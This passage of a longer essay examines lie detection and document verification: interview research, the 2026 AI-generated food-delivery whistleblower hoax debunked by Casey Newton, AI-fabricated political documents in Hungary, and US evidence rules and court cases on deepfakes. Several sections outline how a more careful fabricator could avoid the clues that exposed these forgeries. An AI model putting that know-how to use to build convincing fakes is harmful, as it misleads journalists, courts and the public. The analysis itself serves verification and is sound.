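The experiments on repeated interviews may also have made lying too easy. Masip, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues (2016), in *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception*, pointed out that liars in earlier studies could foresee the questions, which concerned central events, and that participants knew they would be interviewed again. In their own experiment, guilty participants committed a mock crime and then had to claim they had spent the time on several innocent tasks. They could first ask the experimenter as much about those tasks as they liked. The interviewer wanted quick answers to very specific questions, some about minor details such as the colour of an office door, and repeated all the questions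 a week later without warning.

This time the liars were less consistent than the truth-tellers. A statistical rule that used only the consistency of each person's answers classified about 70% of people correctly. When the rule instead used the accuracy of the answers, judged against what the innocent tasks had involved, it classified more than 90% correctly. The interviewers, relying on their own impressions, were right 54% of the time.

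### Questions that liars have not prepared for

If liars agree because they prepared their answers together, an interviewer can ask about something they are unlikely to have prepared. Vrij, Leal and colleagues tested this in *Outsmarting the Liars* (2009) with pairs who had eaten together in a restaurant or were pretending they had. After time to prepare, each person was interviewed alone. The interviewer began with obvious questions, such as what they had done in the restaurant, then asked about space and time: where the two had sat in relation to the front door, who had finished eating first, and how long the food had taken to arrive. Each person also had to draw the restaurant's layout.

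Lying and honest pairs agreed equally well on the obvious questions, but the liars contradicted each other more on the unexpected ones. Classifying participants by their agreement on the unexpected questions gave the right answer for between 60% and 80% of them, with the drawings giving the best results. If the errors fell equally on liars and truth-tellers, those rates correspond to likelihood ratios of 1.5 and 4. The unexpected questions work because they restore something close to Lewis's condition. Each liar must answer without knowing what the other will say, while two honest diners can both consult a memory of the same room. A drawing probably helps because an imaginary restaurant can be laid out in many ways, whereas two liars who guess which of them finished first will agree half the time.

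MI5 had guarded against questions like these by sending its double agents to the places they were supposed to have spied on. CREST, a British research centre on security threats, warns that preparation protects liars only if they foresee the questions. The technique fails when suspects do foresee them, so a list of good unexpected questions loses its value once it circulates. *Advancing Lie Detection by Inducing Cognitive Load on Liars* notes that earlier methods of lie detection led to countermeasures, and names rehearsal as the likely countermeasure to this one. The method also depends on the suspect finding it hard to improvise, which may not be true of an AI model defending an invented account.

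Honest suspects can fail the test too. Two people who paid no attention to the order in which the plates emptied may guess, and if their guesses differ, they will look like liars. The questions therefore have to be about things that most people would notice but few would think to rehearse.

A researcher can also learn more from a transcript than an interviewer notices at the time. Parkhouse and Ormerod (2018), in *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews*, had 60 students carry out a task around a university campus and 60 others pretend to have done it. Ten trained doctoral students interviewed them one at a time and judged on the spot who was lying. Unexpected questions did not raise the interviewers' accuracy above chance. People who later read the transcripts judged more accurately when the questions had been unexpected, especially if they concerned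 space and time. The interviewees had no partners whose answers could be compared with theirs, so the experiment doesn't contradict the one in the restaurant, but it suggests that answers should be compared afterwards, on paper.

A widely quoted average has a similar problem. A meta-analysis by Vrij and others found 71% accuracy for interview methods of this type, against 56% for ordinary ones. According to Parkhouse and Ormerod, Levine and colleagues objected that the meta-analysis had mixed human judgements with statistical classifications. When the two were separated, accuracy was 62% for human judgements and 78% for statistical classifications.

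### Holding back the evidence

A second method, the Strategic Use of Evidence, works because a guilty suspect doesn't know what the police know. Suppose detectives have found a man's fingerprints on a briefcase from which someone stole a wallet. If they tell him this first, he can say he moved the briefcase to get at a shelf, whether or not that is true. If they don't mention the fingerprints, but ask him to describe his visit and then ask whether he touched any bags, an innocent man will probably mention the briefcase. A thief would rather avoid the subject and may deny touching the briefcase. The detectives reveal the fingerprints only after he has answered.

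In 2005, Maria Hartwig and colleagues tested whether the timing of disclosure affects how well suspects' accounts fit the evidence. Some participants took a wallet from a briefcase in a video shop, while others only moved the briefcase while looking for a film, so the same evidence could point to either group. A week later, the researchers told all of them that they were suspects. Liars' and truth-tellers' accounts fitted the evidence equally well when the interviewer disclosed it early, but liars contradicted it significantly more when the interviewer disclosed it late. The next year, the team trained 41 police recruits in the late-disclosure technique and left another 41 untrained. The trained recruits judged 85% of suspects correctly, compared with 56% for the untrained recruits. The training made no significant difference to how well honest suspects' accounts matched the evidence.

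Later versions release the evidence in steps, from vague to precise. The interviewer might first mention having information that the suspect was in the neighbourhood, and only at the end show video of the suspect entering the house. A liar who adjusts the story at each step ends up contradicting earlier parts of it, so an external record can also expose contradictions within a statement. In experiments by Granhag and colleagues, liars who heard the evidence at the start were about as self-consistent as truth-tellers, but those who heard it in steps were clearly less consistent.

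The method needs evidence that the suspect does not know about, and in many cases there isn't any. A suspect who learns of the evidence from an accomplice or a lawyer can fit the story around it. Liars can also avoid contradicting the evidence by leaving things out. In a 2011 experiment, the difference between liars and truth-tellers was smallest when interviewers asked only for a free account and largest when they asked only specific, closed questions. A large difference can come mostly from the innocent fitting the evidence unusually well, rather than from liars giving themselves away. This happened in one of the stepwise experiments, about a theft from a bookshop, where the guilty fitted the evidence almost as well as when interviewers revealed it at the start.

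In the laboratory, the evidence is also always correct, because the experimenters arranged it. Outside it, a camera's clock may be wrong or a witness may pick out the wrong man, and then an honest suspect will contradict the evidence while a thief might happen to match it. Someone may also have tampered with the record, as MI5 did when it placed a death notice for an agent who had never existed.

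Laboratory lies also differ from real ones. Most participants are students, the crimes are trivial, and the liars are following the experimenter's instructions, whereas a real suspect who lies is breaking a rule. In Parkhouse and Ormerod's experiment, the reward for being believed was £5. Real suspects have more reason to prepare and often more time. *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* (2021), a meta-analysis, found that truth-tellers offer more details that an interviewer could check than liars do, with a medium effect of 0.49. The effect was smaller in studies that gave participants an incentive to seem credible, which suggests that motivation narrows the difference. Honest participants also have an easier task than real witnesses, because they usually describe a harmless event from the same day or week. A real witness may have to describe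 a frightening event months later, so the experiments probably understate how much honest accounts vary.

### When honest accounts change

Many professionals who judge statements treat variation as a bad sign. *Strong, but Wrong* reports that the 95 police officers and 104 students surveyed both tended to believe that lies contain more contradictions than true accounts. *How Dutch legal professionals assess statement credibility* (2026) found that 80.1% of 518 Dutch court rulings on sexual assault used consistency to assess a statement, while 31% used accuracy. A judge who calls a statement consistent may mean any of the four kinds of consistency, and the experiments strongly support only one of them.

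Honest accounts change in several ways, and most of the changes do not mean the witness is wrong. *The effect of credibility assessment techniques on consistency and subsequent memory* summarises an experiment by Gilbert and Fisher in which people recalled the same event twice with different prompts. Details they gave both times were 95% accurate, those they gave only the first time were 93% accurate, and those they gave only the second time were 87% accurate. Contradictory details were rare and only 49% accurate, as expected when at most one of two contradictory answers can be right. Even then, the low figure shows only that the person misremembered something.

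An investigator who counts every new or missing detail as an inconsistency will therefore mostly be counting true information. CREST's guide to inconsistency similarly separates the differences that memory produces naturally from those that may need a closer look. Staying consistent is particularly difficult for people who have lived through the same kind of event many times. *Repeated Recall of Repeated Events* gives domestic violence and stalking as examples. A victim describing one occasion out of dozens can easily attach a detail to the wrong one, then attach it to a different one in the next interview.

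The same reasoning applies to asylum claims, although students describing a lunch are a poor model of people describing persecution. Asylum officials often have few documents from the country the applicant left, so they compare what the applicant said in two or more interviews, sometimes held a long time apart and through different interpreters. The pooled experiments found no difference between liars and truth-tellers when one person's successive statements were compared. An applicant who has memorised a false history could be more consistent than one who is trying to remember a real one. An official who refuses a claim because the applicant mentioned an arrest only in the second interview is treating something honest people routinely do as a sign of lying. The official would learn more by asking why the applicant didn't mention the arrest earlier and by looking for evidence outside the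 interviews that could confirm it or rule it out.

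## The food-delivery whistleblower and his 18-page report

A reporter whose source is an anonymous internet account may have only messages and files to go on, and the source may have made all of them. In January 2026, one such source sent Casey Newton, the American technology journalist who founded the newsletter Platformer, a fake staff badge and a fake internal company report to back up a story that millions of people had already seen. Newton tells the story in Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*.

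### The post

On Friday 2 January, a new Reddit account called Trowaway_whistleblow posted a confession. The poster claimed to be a software engineer at a large food-delivery company he did not name. He wrote that the company charged customers a "regulatory response fee" and spent it on lobbying against drivers' unions. He also wrote that it gave each driver a hidden "desperation score", and that drivers who instantly accepted badly paid orders stopped seeing better ones. *DoorDash's CEO blasts 'appalling' claim that a major delivery app gives drivers* (Pringle, 2026) reports that he also accused the company of delaying ordinary orders by five to ten minutes so that priority orders would seem fast, and of putting a driver "benefit fee" into a slush fund. He said he was drunk, angry and using a burner laptop at a public library.

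The post received about 86,000 upvotes, and a screenshot of it drew more than 36 million views on X. DoorDash's chief executive, Tony Xu, replied the next day that the post was not about his company. Axios' *DoorDash responds to AI hoax* (2026) quotes a similar denial from Andrew Macdonald, the executive responsible for Uber Eats, who suspected that the story was "completely made up". He was right, but the denials were weak evidence of a hoax, because executives would probably deny a true accusation too.

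Many readers believed the post because delivery companies had done similar things. Newton mentions DoorDash's past treatment of drivers' tips and Greyball, a secret Uber system for evading law enforcement. Jones (2026) reports in *AI-generated Reddit post shows challenges in detecting fact from fiction* that some news outlets also lent the allegations credibility. But the press had covered the DoorDash and Uber scandals, so an outsider could have written a post consistent with them as easily as an insider could.

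### The badge and the report

Newton messaged the author through Reddit and gave him a contact on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The author replied nine minutes later. He said other news organisations had wanted more personal information than he was willing to risk, and offered a photograph of his employee badge with the name blurred. The badge, for Uber Eats, looked plausible. When Newton asked for more, the author said he was afraid of getting caught, but agreed to see what he could find.

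The next morning he sent an 18-page report titled "AllocNet-T: High-Dimensional Temporal Supply State Modeling". It carried the name of Uber's "Marketplace Dynamics Group", a date in October 2024 and the word "Confidential" on every page. Most of it described the AI system behind the desperation score, with charts, diagrams and formulas, but it also supported every other claim in the post. One section covered "Greyballing" to evade regulators. The last pages described plans to use Apple Watch data to find distressed drivers who might accept lower pay, and to listen through their phones for crying and arguments.

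Newton admits that the report fooled him at first. It resembled many AI papers he had read, and he didn't have the technical knowledge to see that it was nonsense. He also wanted the scoop. The source pressed him by saying that other reporters had the report too and asking when he would publish.

The story lost credibility when Newton looked for evidence that the source had not supplied. He asked for a current or former colleague who could help explain the report, and the source answered, "Not really". Newton then uploaded the badge to Gemini, Google's AI model, which can detect an invisible watermark that Google's image generator leaves in its pictures. The check showed that Google's AI had generated or edited most or all of the badge. Newton told the source he now needed a name and a LinkedIn profile. The source said goodbye, and a few hours later he deleted his Signal account.

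### When a long document took long to write

Newton writes that for most of his career he would have found such a report convincing "in large part because it would have taken so long to put together". He could not imagine anyone writing 18 technical pages just to trick a reporter. A program can now write such a report in minutes and make the badge in seconds.

His old reasoning was sound, but it no longer works. Suppose, for illustration, that one genuine whistleblower in five has a detailed internal report to send, and that one hoaxer in 500 would write one by hand. A whistleblower is then 100 times as likely as a hoaxer to send such a report. If a program makes the job so easy that one hoaxer in five sends a report, this likelihood ratio falls to 1, and receiving a report is no longer evidence that the source is genuine. Easier forgery probably also attracts people who would not have attempted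 a hoax before, so a reporter should be more doubtful of an anonymous source even before opening any file.

The labour involved deterred pranksters, but not people with a strong motive or a salary for doing it, such as the officers of B.1.a. It also did not protect the Indian news site The Wire, which published two stories about Meta's XCheck programme in 2022 based on documents that Meta called fabrications. Newslaundry (2022) reports that The Wire then apologised, blamed deception by a member of its investigation team, and acknowledged that outside experts could have exposed the deception if consulted before publication.

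Checking documents has not become easier in the same way. Alexios Mantzarlis, who co-writes a newsletter on digital deception, told Newton that fabricators can now keep reporters busy with plausible evidence on a scale that was impossible before. He assumed that this hoax was a prank, but noted that Russian influence operations also try to waste journalists' time. EDMO's *The Endgame for Hungary* (2026), a briefing on that year's Hungarian election, describes a possible example. Suspicious e-mail accounts sent the fact-checking site Lakmusz many fake posts from a network of automated accounts, perhaps so that a debunking would bring the posts more attention.

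### What a more careful fabricator could fix

The source's own writing contained signs of the hoax. The report was supposedly a technical paper about an AI system, but it included a long section on regulators for no obvious reason. The Reddit post was also in much better English than the author's replies to comments or his messages to Newton. A more careful fabricator could have avoided both problems by asking the program for a narrower report and having it write his messages too. The difference in English was weak evidence, since a real engineer who writes badly might use a chatbot to polish an important post.

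People could tell the badge was fake only by comparing it with something he didn't control. He could have avoided the watermark by using an image generator that doesn't add one, so the lack of a watermark would not have proved the badge real. The Verge, a technology news site, also received a badge, and Engadget's *Viral Reddit post critical of food delivery apps may have been AI-generated* (2026) reports that it read "Uber Eats" rather than "Uber". He could have corrected that by looking at a picture of a real badge.

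Newton also showed the report to a former engineer at a ride-sharing company, who found various mistakes. The engineer explained that such companies describe the findings of their experiments in narrowly focused documents and do not put sinister plans for exploiting people in writing. This sign of fabrication is harder to remove, because a more realistic report, such as a neutral account of one experiment on driver pay, would be less damning. A fabricator would need a set of dull documents from which the reporter could infer the scandal, much as the German staff inferred an attack on Calais from scattered reports. A program could draft those documents quickly.

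Supplying a colleague would have been harder still. The source's refusal to name one proved little, because real whistleblowers also fear exposure. He could have invented a profile or played the colleague himself. But Newton could also have looked for Uber employees on his own, and a fabricator can't control what strangers tell a reporter. In February 2026, for example, a fake trade-press story about OpenAI's Super Bowl advert circulated alongside a fake website. Fortune (2026) reports that the journalist named in the byline announced that she had not written it.

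The close fit between the report and the post was itself suspicious. Employees usually write internal reports before anyone makes an accusation, and for other purposes, so a genuine one will probably support some of a whistleblower's claims and not mention others. A whistleblower could innocently produce a perfect fit by writing the post with the report open in front of him. But then every accusation should be something such a report would cover, and a fee for lobbying against unions does not belong in a paper on modelling the supply of drivers. A simpler explanation is that someone gave the post to a chatbot and asked for a document to support it. The post was only 586 words long, according to the Verge article excerpted in Slashdot's *Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an AI Scam*, so it would have made a convenient prompt. In that case, the report was not independent evidence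 for the post's claims.

### Real documents mixed with false ones

Newton compares the hoax with two older forgeries. In 2004 the CBS programme *60 Minutes* broadcast allegations about President George W. Bush's time in the Texas Air National Guard, relying on memos that turned out to be forged. The memos were supposedly typed in the early 1970s but looked like the work of a modern word processor. Critics noticed this by comparing them with the office machines of the period, not by finding a contradiction between them. In 2017, two days before the final vote in the French presidential election, Russian military intelligence leaked a mix of real and fake e-mails connected with Emmanuel Macron's campaign. Newton observes that the real ones made the fakes more believable.

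Verifying a sample of a large leak can miss forgeries mixed in with real documents. Suppose a leak contains 1,000 e-mails, ten of them forged, and a reporter picks twenty at random and checks each with its sender or recipient. There is an 82% chance that all twenty will be genuine. The reporter could then reasonably conclude that most of the leak is real, but the scandal may depend on one of the ten forgeries. The Germans made a similar mistake in 1944, when prisoners from real units confirmed part of what the double agents had reported. The reporter needs to verify the e-mails that the story relies on, however many others have passed.

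A forger can also attach a fake to somebody else's genuine release. The German broadcaster DW found that the release of official files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein set off a surge of AI-generated and manipulated material. Lead Stories' September *Fact Check* (2026) examines a picture that supposedly showed the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, with Epstein. Early versions contained Google's watermark. They also displayed case and document numbers, as if the picture came from the files, but the numbers matched no record in the US Justice Department's online library. In May, less than a week after the US Defense Department began releasing files on UFOs, a supposed memo from January 1994 about an "unidentified humanoid" appeared on X. An earlier Lead Stories *Fact Check* (2026) reports that a search of the department's site found only a different report from January 1994, about pilots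 who saw an unidentified object over Kazakhstan.

Lead Stories notes that a document that is mostly text gives too little visual information to show whether AI made it. The official collections were more useful because anyone could search them for the supposed original. Newton had no such collection. Uber could have searched its own files for the report, but few people would have believed the company if it said the report wasn't there.

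### A party programme that the party had not written

Also in November 2025, Index, a government-aligned Hungarian news outlet, published an unsigned article about hundreds of pages that it presented as the opposition Tisza Party's secret economic programme, including large tax increases. The pro-government newspaper *Magyar Nemzet* wrote in *Brutal HUF 1300bn Austerity Plan* (2025) that the chapters were "authenticated by several signatures". Those signatures were part of the disputed documents, so they could not show who had written the documents. Tisza immediately called the documents fabricated and sued.

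The Budapest Metropolitan Court heard from the editor of Index and Tisza's tax adviser, and ruled for Tisza in January 2026. Daily News Hungary's *Court ruling deals further blow to Fidesz campaign, Tisza leader Magyar claims* reports party leader Péter Magyar's account of the ruling. He said the court had found that AI had "hallucinated" some of the references, meaning that they did not exist. Magyar was not a neutral source, but Index lost the case for good later that year. According to Daily News Hungary, the court also noted that the documents lacked official markings and referred incorrectly to the party's internal structures. When Magyar was about to become prime minister, Index published a correction admitting that the material had no connection with Tisza.

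Anyone can expose a false reference by looking it up, but a careful forger can check it first. A forger who has seen a real party document can easily copy its official markings. Mistakes about the party's structure are harder to avoid without an insider's help. The court had also just dealt with another Index article, about a forged tax proposal attributed to the party's economic cabinet, a body that did not exist.

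Bence Balogh, then an economist at Századvég, a think tank close to the government, noticed something wrong with the programme before the courts did. When his employer asked him to analyse it, he saw what he considered clear signs of AI errors and suggested working on Tisza's real policies instead. Daily News Hungary reports his claim that he was told "not to deal with whether it was true or not".

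## Courts that authenticate a document by its contents

The Budapest court noticed problems in the disputed programme's contents, such as missing official markings. American courts also judge documents by their contents, under a rule that became law in 1975, when forging a convincing document usually took skill and time.

### A low bar for admission

Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which governs authentication in US federal courts, requires the party offering an item to supply enough evidence to justify a finding that it is genuine. A letter meets this standard if the judge concludes that a reasonable juror could find it genuine, even if the judge is not convinced. If the judge admits the letter, the other side can still argue that it is a forgery, and the jury decides.

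The drafters deliberately set a low standard. Their notes, reprinted in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2011), cite the criticism that the older common law hardly hindered forgers but made honest parties spend a lot of time and money. Under Rule 902, some items need no outside proof of authenticity. A document with a public seal qualifies because forgery is a crime and "detection is fairly easy and certain", and a newspaper qualifies because the likelihood of forgery is "slight indeed". This reasoning concerns how likely a document is to be genuine before anyone examines it. If nearly every newspaper that reaches a court is genuine, proving each one wastes effort. The fake trade-press story about OpenAI's Super Bowl advert suggests that this assumption is less safe than it was.

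Rule 901(b) lists examples of sufficient evidence. A witness can testify to having seen the defendant sign a contract, or an expert can compare handwriting with an authenticated specimen. Rule 901(b)(4) lets the proponent rely on the item's "appearance, contents, substance, internal patterns, or other distinctive characteristics," considered along with the circumstances. The drafters mention language patterns, which can count for or against authenticity, and knowledge of facts "known peculiarly to" the supposed author. A program given enough of someone's e-mails can imitate their language, but it can't supply facts that only the supposed author knows unless the person using it has found them out.

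### Letters that answer other letters

The reply letter is the clearest case of authentication by contents. The textbook section *§ 28.06 Distinctive Characteristics* describes how it works. Someone mails a correctly addressed letter with a return address, and it does not come back. Later a letter arrives, apparently from the addressee, that responds to what the first letter said. That is enough to admit the reply. The method is not foolproof, but few other people would know what was in the first letter.

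Suppose the first letter asks whether a merchant will take 340 barrels of herring at Hull on 3 March. Nine in ten genuine replies might mention herring, compared with one in a thousand forged by someone who had not seen the letter. The likelihood ratio for a reply that mentions herring would be 900. A forger could use an AI model to write a more fluent reply, but the model would not have the letter either, so the ratio would stay the same. The reply is convincing because it matches the first letter, and it would be much less convincing if it were only free of contradictions.

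The ratio falls if a forger could have guessed or seen the first letter. Almost anyone could answer a request for a price list, and an intruder who can read someone's e-mail can answer any message in it. A dishonest proponent could also write both letters. The drafters partly guard against this by requiring that the reply answer a "duly authenticated" letter, so the proponent needs some evidence that the first letter is authentic besides its agreement with the second.

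### A profile page that others could have made

In 2014 a federal appeals court in New York considered what a document's contents prove when several people know the same facts. Judge Debra Ann Livingston (2014) gave the court's reasons in *United States v. Zhyltsou*, which lawyers usually cite as *United States v. Vayner*, after a co-defendant. Prosecutors accused Aliaksandr Zhyltsou of supplying a forged birth certificate to Vladyslav Timku, who wanted to avoid military service in Ukraine by pretending to have a baby daughter. Timku testified that Zhyltsou had sent the certificate from a Gmail address with the username "azmadeuz". No other witness directly connected Zhyltsou with that address.

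Near the end of the trial, the prosecution produced a printout from VK, a Russian social network. The profile had Zhyltsou's photograph and a version of his name. It listed two workplaces that Timku had already mentioned and gave "Azmadeuz" as a Skype username. In closing, the prosecutor told the jurors that the page confirmed other facts they had learned about the defendant, and they convicted him.

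The appeals court held that the trial judge should not have admitted the page. There was no evidence that Zhyltsou had created it or even had a VK account, and the agent who presented it did not know whether VK checked its users' identities. Livingston accepted that contents alone can authenticate a document if they concern something obscure enough. But Timku knew the facts on the page, others probably did too, and some of them might have had reasons to create a false profile. She wrote that if prosecutors had found a flyer in the street with Zhyltsou's Skype address on it, the trial judge would surely have wanted evidence that it came from him.

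The error was serious because the case otherwise depended on Timku, who had pleaded guilty to three felonies involving deceit. The page seemed to corroborate him, but if he had made it himself, it would have agreed with his testimony whether or not Zhyltsou was guilty. Livingston observed that jurors might well have suspected Timku could fabricate evidence to support his story. The court ordered a new trial but did not say what would have been enough to authenticate the page.

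Two years later, in *United States v. Encarnacion-Lafontaine*, the same court upheld the use of Facebook messages against a defendant. The government had shown that someone had used the accounts from internet addresses linked to computers near him. These connection records are harder to fake than a profile because a fabricator can't create them just by filling in a web page.

Some state courts require less evidence of authenticity. *§ 28.06 Distinctive Characteristics* describes *Parker v. State*, in which the Delaware Supreme Court listed several features that authenticated a Facebook post. One was its reference to an altercation between Parker and someone named Brown. Anyone who had seen or heard about the altercation could have mentioned it, so the reference was weak evidence by itself.

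### An invented witness in a California housing dispute

The forgeries in these cases needed no AI, but in *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a housing dispute in California, the judge found that the plaintiffs had submitted AI-made videos as a witness's testimony. According to eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025), Ariel and Maridol Mendones, who were representing themselves, asked the court in March 2025 for summary judgment, a ruling in their favour without a trial. Judge Victoria Kolakowski suspected that nine of their exhibits were altered or AI-generated, including two videos of a woman called Geri Haas, photographs from a Ring doorbell camera, and screenshots of group chats.

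The videos were poor fakes. One looped, and the woman spoke in a monotone, with mouth movements that did not match her words. Kolakowski compared the two videos with a third video of Haas that the plaintiffs had also submitted and that appeared to be genuine. The accent, rhythm, gestures and choice of words were so different that she concluded the two suspect videos did not show the person in the third. The doorbell photographs showed a man in colour against a black-and-white background.

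Michael Berman, writing for the electronic-evidence group EDRM, quotes the judge's order. The plaintiffs swore that one group chat came from Instagram and the other from Zoom, but both screenshots had the same menu bar. The metadata, the information stored in a file about how and when a device made it, included a copyright claim, which is unusual, and Kolakowski suspected that someone had added material later. At a hearing in June, Maridol Mendones said that some of the witnesses in the suspect exhibits were dead or that she could not contact them.

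One of Judge Kolakowski's arguments was weaker. Maridol Mendones acknowledged that the videos involved AI, but blamed Haas for supplying the testimony. Kolakowski rejected this explanation because the metadata listed an iPhone 6 Plus as the device that recorded one of the videos, and that model is too old to run Apple's AI features. But Haas or anyone else could have used another company's program on a different device, and the judge already doubted the metadata. Berman compares the argument to *Rossbach v. Montefiore*, where an expert showed that the plaintiff's iPhone 5 could not have displayed an emoji in her supposed screenshot. The evidence in *Rossbach* was stronger because it contradicted the exhibit itself.

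Most of the clues in *Mendones* were contradictions within the plaintiffs' own file. A more careful fabricator could have used a better video generator and left out the genuine recording of Haas. Kolakowski remained suspicious of four other exhibits, but wrote that the court lacked the "time, funding, or technical expertise" to settle whether they were authentic. Consistency checks caught the careless fakes but couldn't establish that the remaining exhibits were genuine.

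The plaintiffs requested a hearing by contesting Kolakowski's tentative ruling, but then did not attend. In September 2025, she dismissed the case permanently. She considered excluding only the fabricated exhibits, but thought that would be "effectively toothless", because other fakes might get past the court or the opposing party. She did not refer the plaintiffs for criminal prosecution, which she considered both too severe and an insufficient remedy. Futurism's *Burden of Spoof* reports that they asked her to reconsider, arguing that she had not proved the use of AI, and that she refused in November.

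### A rule for AI's conclusions

The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has drafted two rules about AI. Proposed Rule 707 covers material that everyone agrees came from a machine, such as a program's conclusion that two faces match. Draft Rule 901(c) covers material that one side suspects is an AI fabrication. Neither was in force in late 2026.

Under Rule 702, an expert witness who relies on an AI program must show that its methods are reliable. But a police officer might run the program and report its answer without knowing how it works. Proposed Rule 707 would hold that answer to the same standards as an expert's opinion. UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* reports that the committee voted eight to one in 2025 to publish the proposal for comment, but stressed that publication did not imply the rule should become law. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026)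 received more than 70 written comments and heard testimony at two hearings.

Judge Jesse Furman (2026) writes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that the committee revised the rule in May 2026 but held it back for further study. The original covered "machine-generated" evidence, which most commenters thought too broad, so the revised version refers to artificial intelligence. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output, but in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. A program's output therefore could not qualify just by being detailed and free of contradictions.

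Supporters of a rule say that courts already face the problem. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Some critics feared that Rule 707 would encourage the practice, but the law professor Andrea Roth answered that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Jeffrey Bellin, another law professor, argues that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026). His title proposes a "Hearsay Solution", but the committee doubts that the hearsay rule applies, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a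 program.

The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) supports Rule 707's aims but opposes the rule, arguing that its wording would probably let in more unreliable evidence. Others think the rule is premature. One witness, whose statement appears in a testimony packet from U.S. Courts (2026), searched the case law in January and found no attempt to offer generative AI's conclusions without an expert. That search may have missed the facial-recognition programs and similar tools that worry the rule's supporters, because many of those tools are not generative.

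### A rule for suspected fakes

Under the draft Rule 901(c), an opponent who alleges that an item is an AI fabrication would have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it is fake. The proponent would then have to persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic. At present, the judge only has to decide that a reasonable juror could find it authentic.

The committee adds in the draft's explanatory note that, once the opponent has produced this evidence, the proponent could not succeed just by using one of the methods listed in Rule 901(b), which include identification by contents and by a familiar voice. Audrey Mitchell, a law student writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, describes *USA v. Khalilian*, in which the defence argued that a recording of threats might be a deepfake. When the prosecution offered a witness who knew the defendant's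 voice, the judge replied, "That's probably enough to get it in." Under the draft, that testimony would ordinarily not be enough if the defence had real evidence of fabrication, because someone who knows a voice may honestly mistake a good copy for it.

The draft would also apply to self-authenticating items, which currently need no outside proof. The committee gives newspapers as the most obvious example of such items at risk, although the drafters in the 1970s saw no danger in accepting them.

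For now, the committee does not think a change is justified. Furman reports that few courts have dealt with deepfakes, and only fifteen judges who responded to a Federal Judicial Center survey had. The committee is drafting a rule anyway, because the federal process takes years and the technology changes quickly. Bellin likewise thinks that existing rules let courts deter and detect forgeries, including those made by AI. William Matthewman, in *The Coming Use and Misuse of Artificial Intelligence in the Courtroom*, argues from a judge's perspective that the existing rules are insufficient.

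The number of known cases is a poor measure of how many fakes there are, because it omits those nobody noticed. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Texas case in which an informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material, and a federal court indicted someone based on it. The government later dropped the case without giving a reason on the docket, and the fabrication came out when a court sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. The rule-makers learned of it only because a judge mentioned it in a survey response. Nobody has established that AI produced the material, but the case shows that a fabrication can lead to an indictment before anyone tests it.

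The draft would also do little about the best fakes. An opponent must produce some evidence of fabrication before the higher standard applies, and a good fake leaves little. The National Center for State Courts warns in *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts* that detection tools are still unreliable, especially on files altered by even a simple filter. A defendant who knows that a recording is fake because the conversation never happened may have only his own testimony, and the draft leaves open whether a judge would accept that as sufficient evidence.

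In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that Rule 707 could not take effect for more than three years. The committee scheduled an October symposium on whether either rule was needed, according to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, a letter from Lawyers for Civil Justice. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are slowly moving toward shelving the project. States can act separately, and Practice Source's *What happens when AI deepfakes fool a judge?* describes a Louisiana law that requires lawyers to verify digital evidence and moves disputes about it ahead of trial.

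### Genuine evidence dismissed as fake

Stricter checks can also exclude genuine evidence. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 recordings offered in court are fake, and that a detection tool catches 90% of fakes but wrongly flags 10% of genuine recordings. It will flag 18 fakes and 98 genuine recordings, so a judge who excluded everything it flagged would keep out more than five genuine recordings for every fake. This is one reason to investigate flagged recordings further rather than exclude them automatically.

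A lawyer can also exploit general doubt without using a tool. If jurors know that anyone can fake a video, a guilty defendant may persuade them to disbelieve a real one, an advantage known as the "liar's dividend". Draft Rule 901(c) does not directly address this problem. The committee's note relies instead on judges' existing powers to exclude evidence that would distract or confuse the jury and to stop lawyers from making accusations with no basis in the evidence.

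The note cites two rulings as examples. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld a decision to exclude a demonstration of how easily someone could fake a text message, because the defence had not connected it to the messages in the case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a defence lawyer told jurors, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". The defence won, but the court overturned the judgment. The judge evidently thought the accusation might have affected the result, but the ruling does not show how much it did, or how often jurors reject genuine recordings.

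Excluding such arguments can also hurt a defendant who is right that a text message is fake but can't prove it, because jurors who don't know how easily someone could have made it may give it too much weight. The draft would let him challenge that message if he had some evidence against it, but a judge could still exclude a general demonstration of how easily such messages can be faked.

### Weighing evidence together

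Jurors rarely consider each exhibit separately. The legal scholars Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo argue that jurors decide which side's explanation better fits the evidence as a whole, partly by considering consistency and coherence. Allen and Pardo think probability theory describes this process badly. Lazic (2026), in *Relative Plausibility Versus Probabilism*, replies that probability theory does not require assessing evidence one item at a time. Assessing items together can also keep jurors from counting the same information twice when the items depend on one another.

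Lazic imagines an eyewitness who clears the defendant with a story so unusual that it sounds invented. A second, independent eyewitness then tells a similar story. Together the two accounts may carry more weight than the sum of their separate weights, because two liars would hardly ever invent the same strange story independently. This is Lewis's argument, and it needs conditional independence or something close to it. If one person or program wrote both statements, they could match whether or not the story was true, and a juror could not tell from reading them together whether they had a single author.

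The prosecutor in *Vayner* told jurors that the profile page confirmed what they had already heard, which invited them to weigh the evidence together. To do that properly, they had to ask whether Timku, or someone who knew the same facts, might have made the page. In *Mendones*, assessing the exhibits together worked even though they all came from the plaintiffs, because the judge was looking for contradictions. If two exhibits contradict each other, at least one is probably wrong, whoever supplied them.

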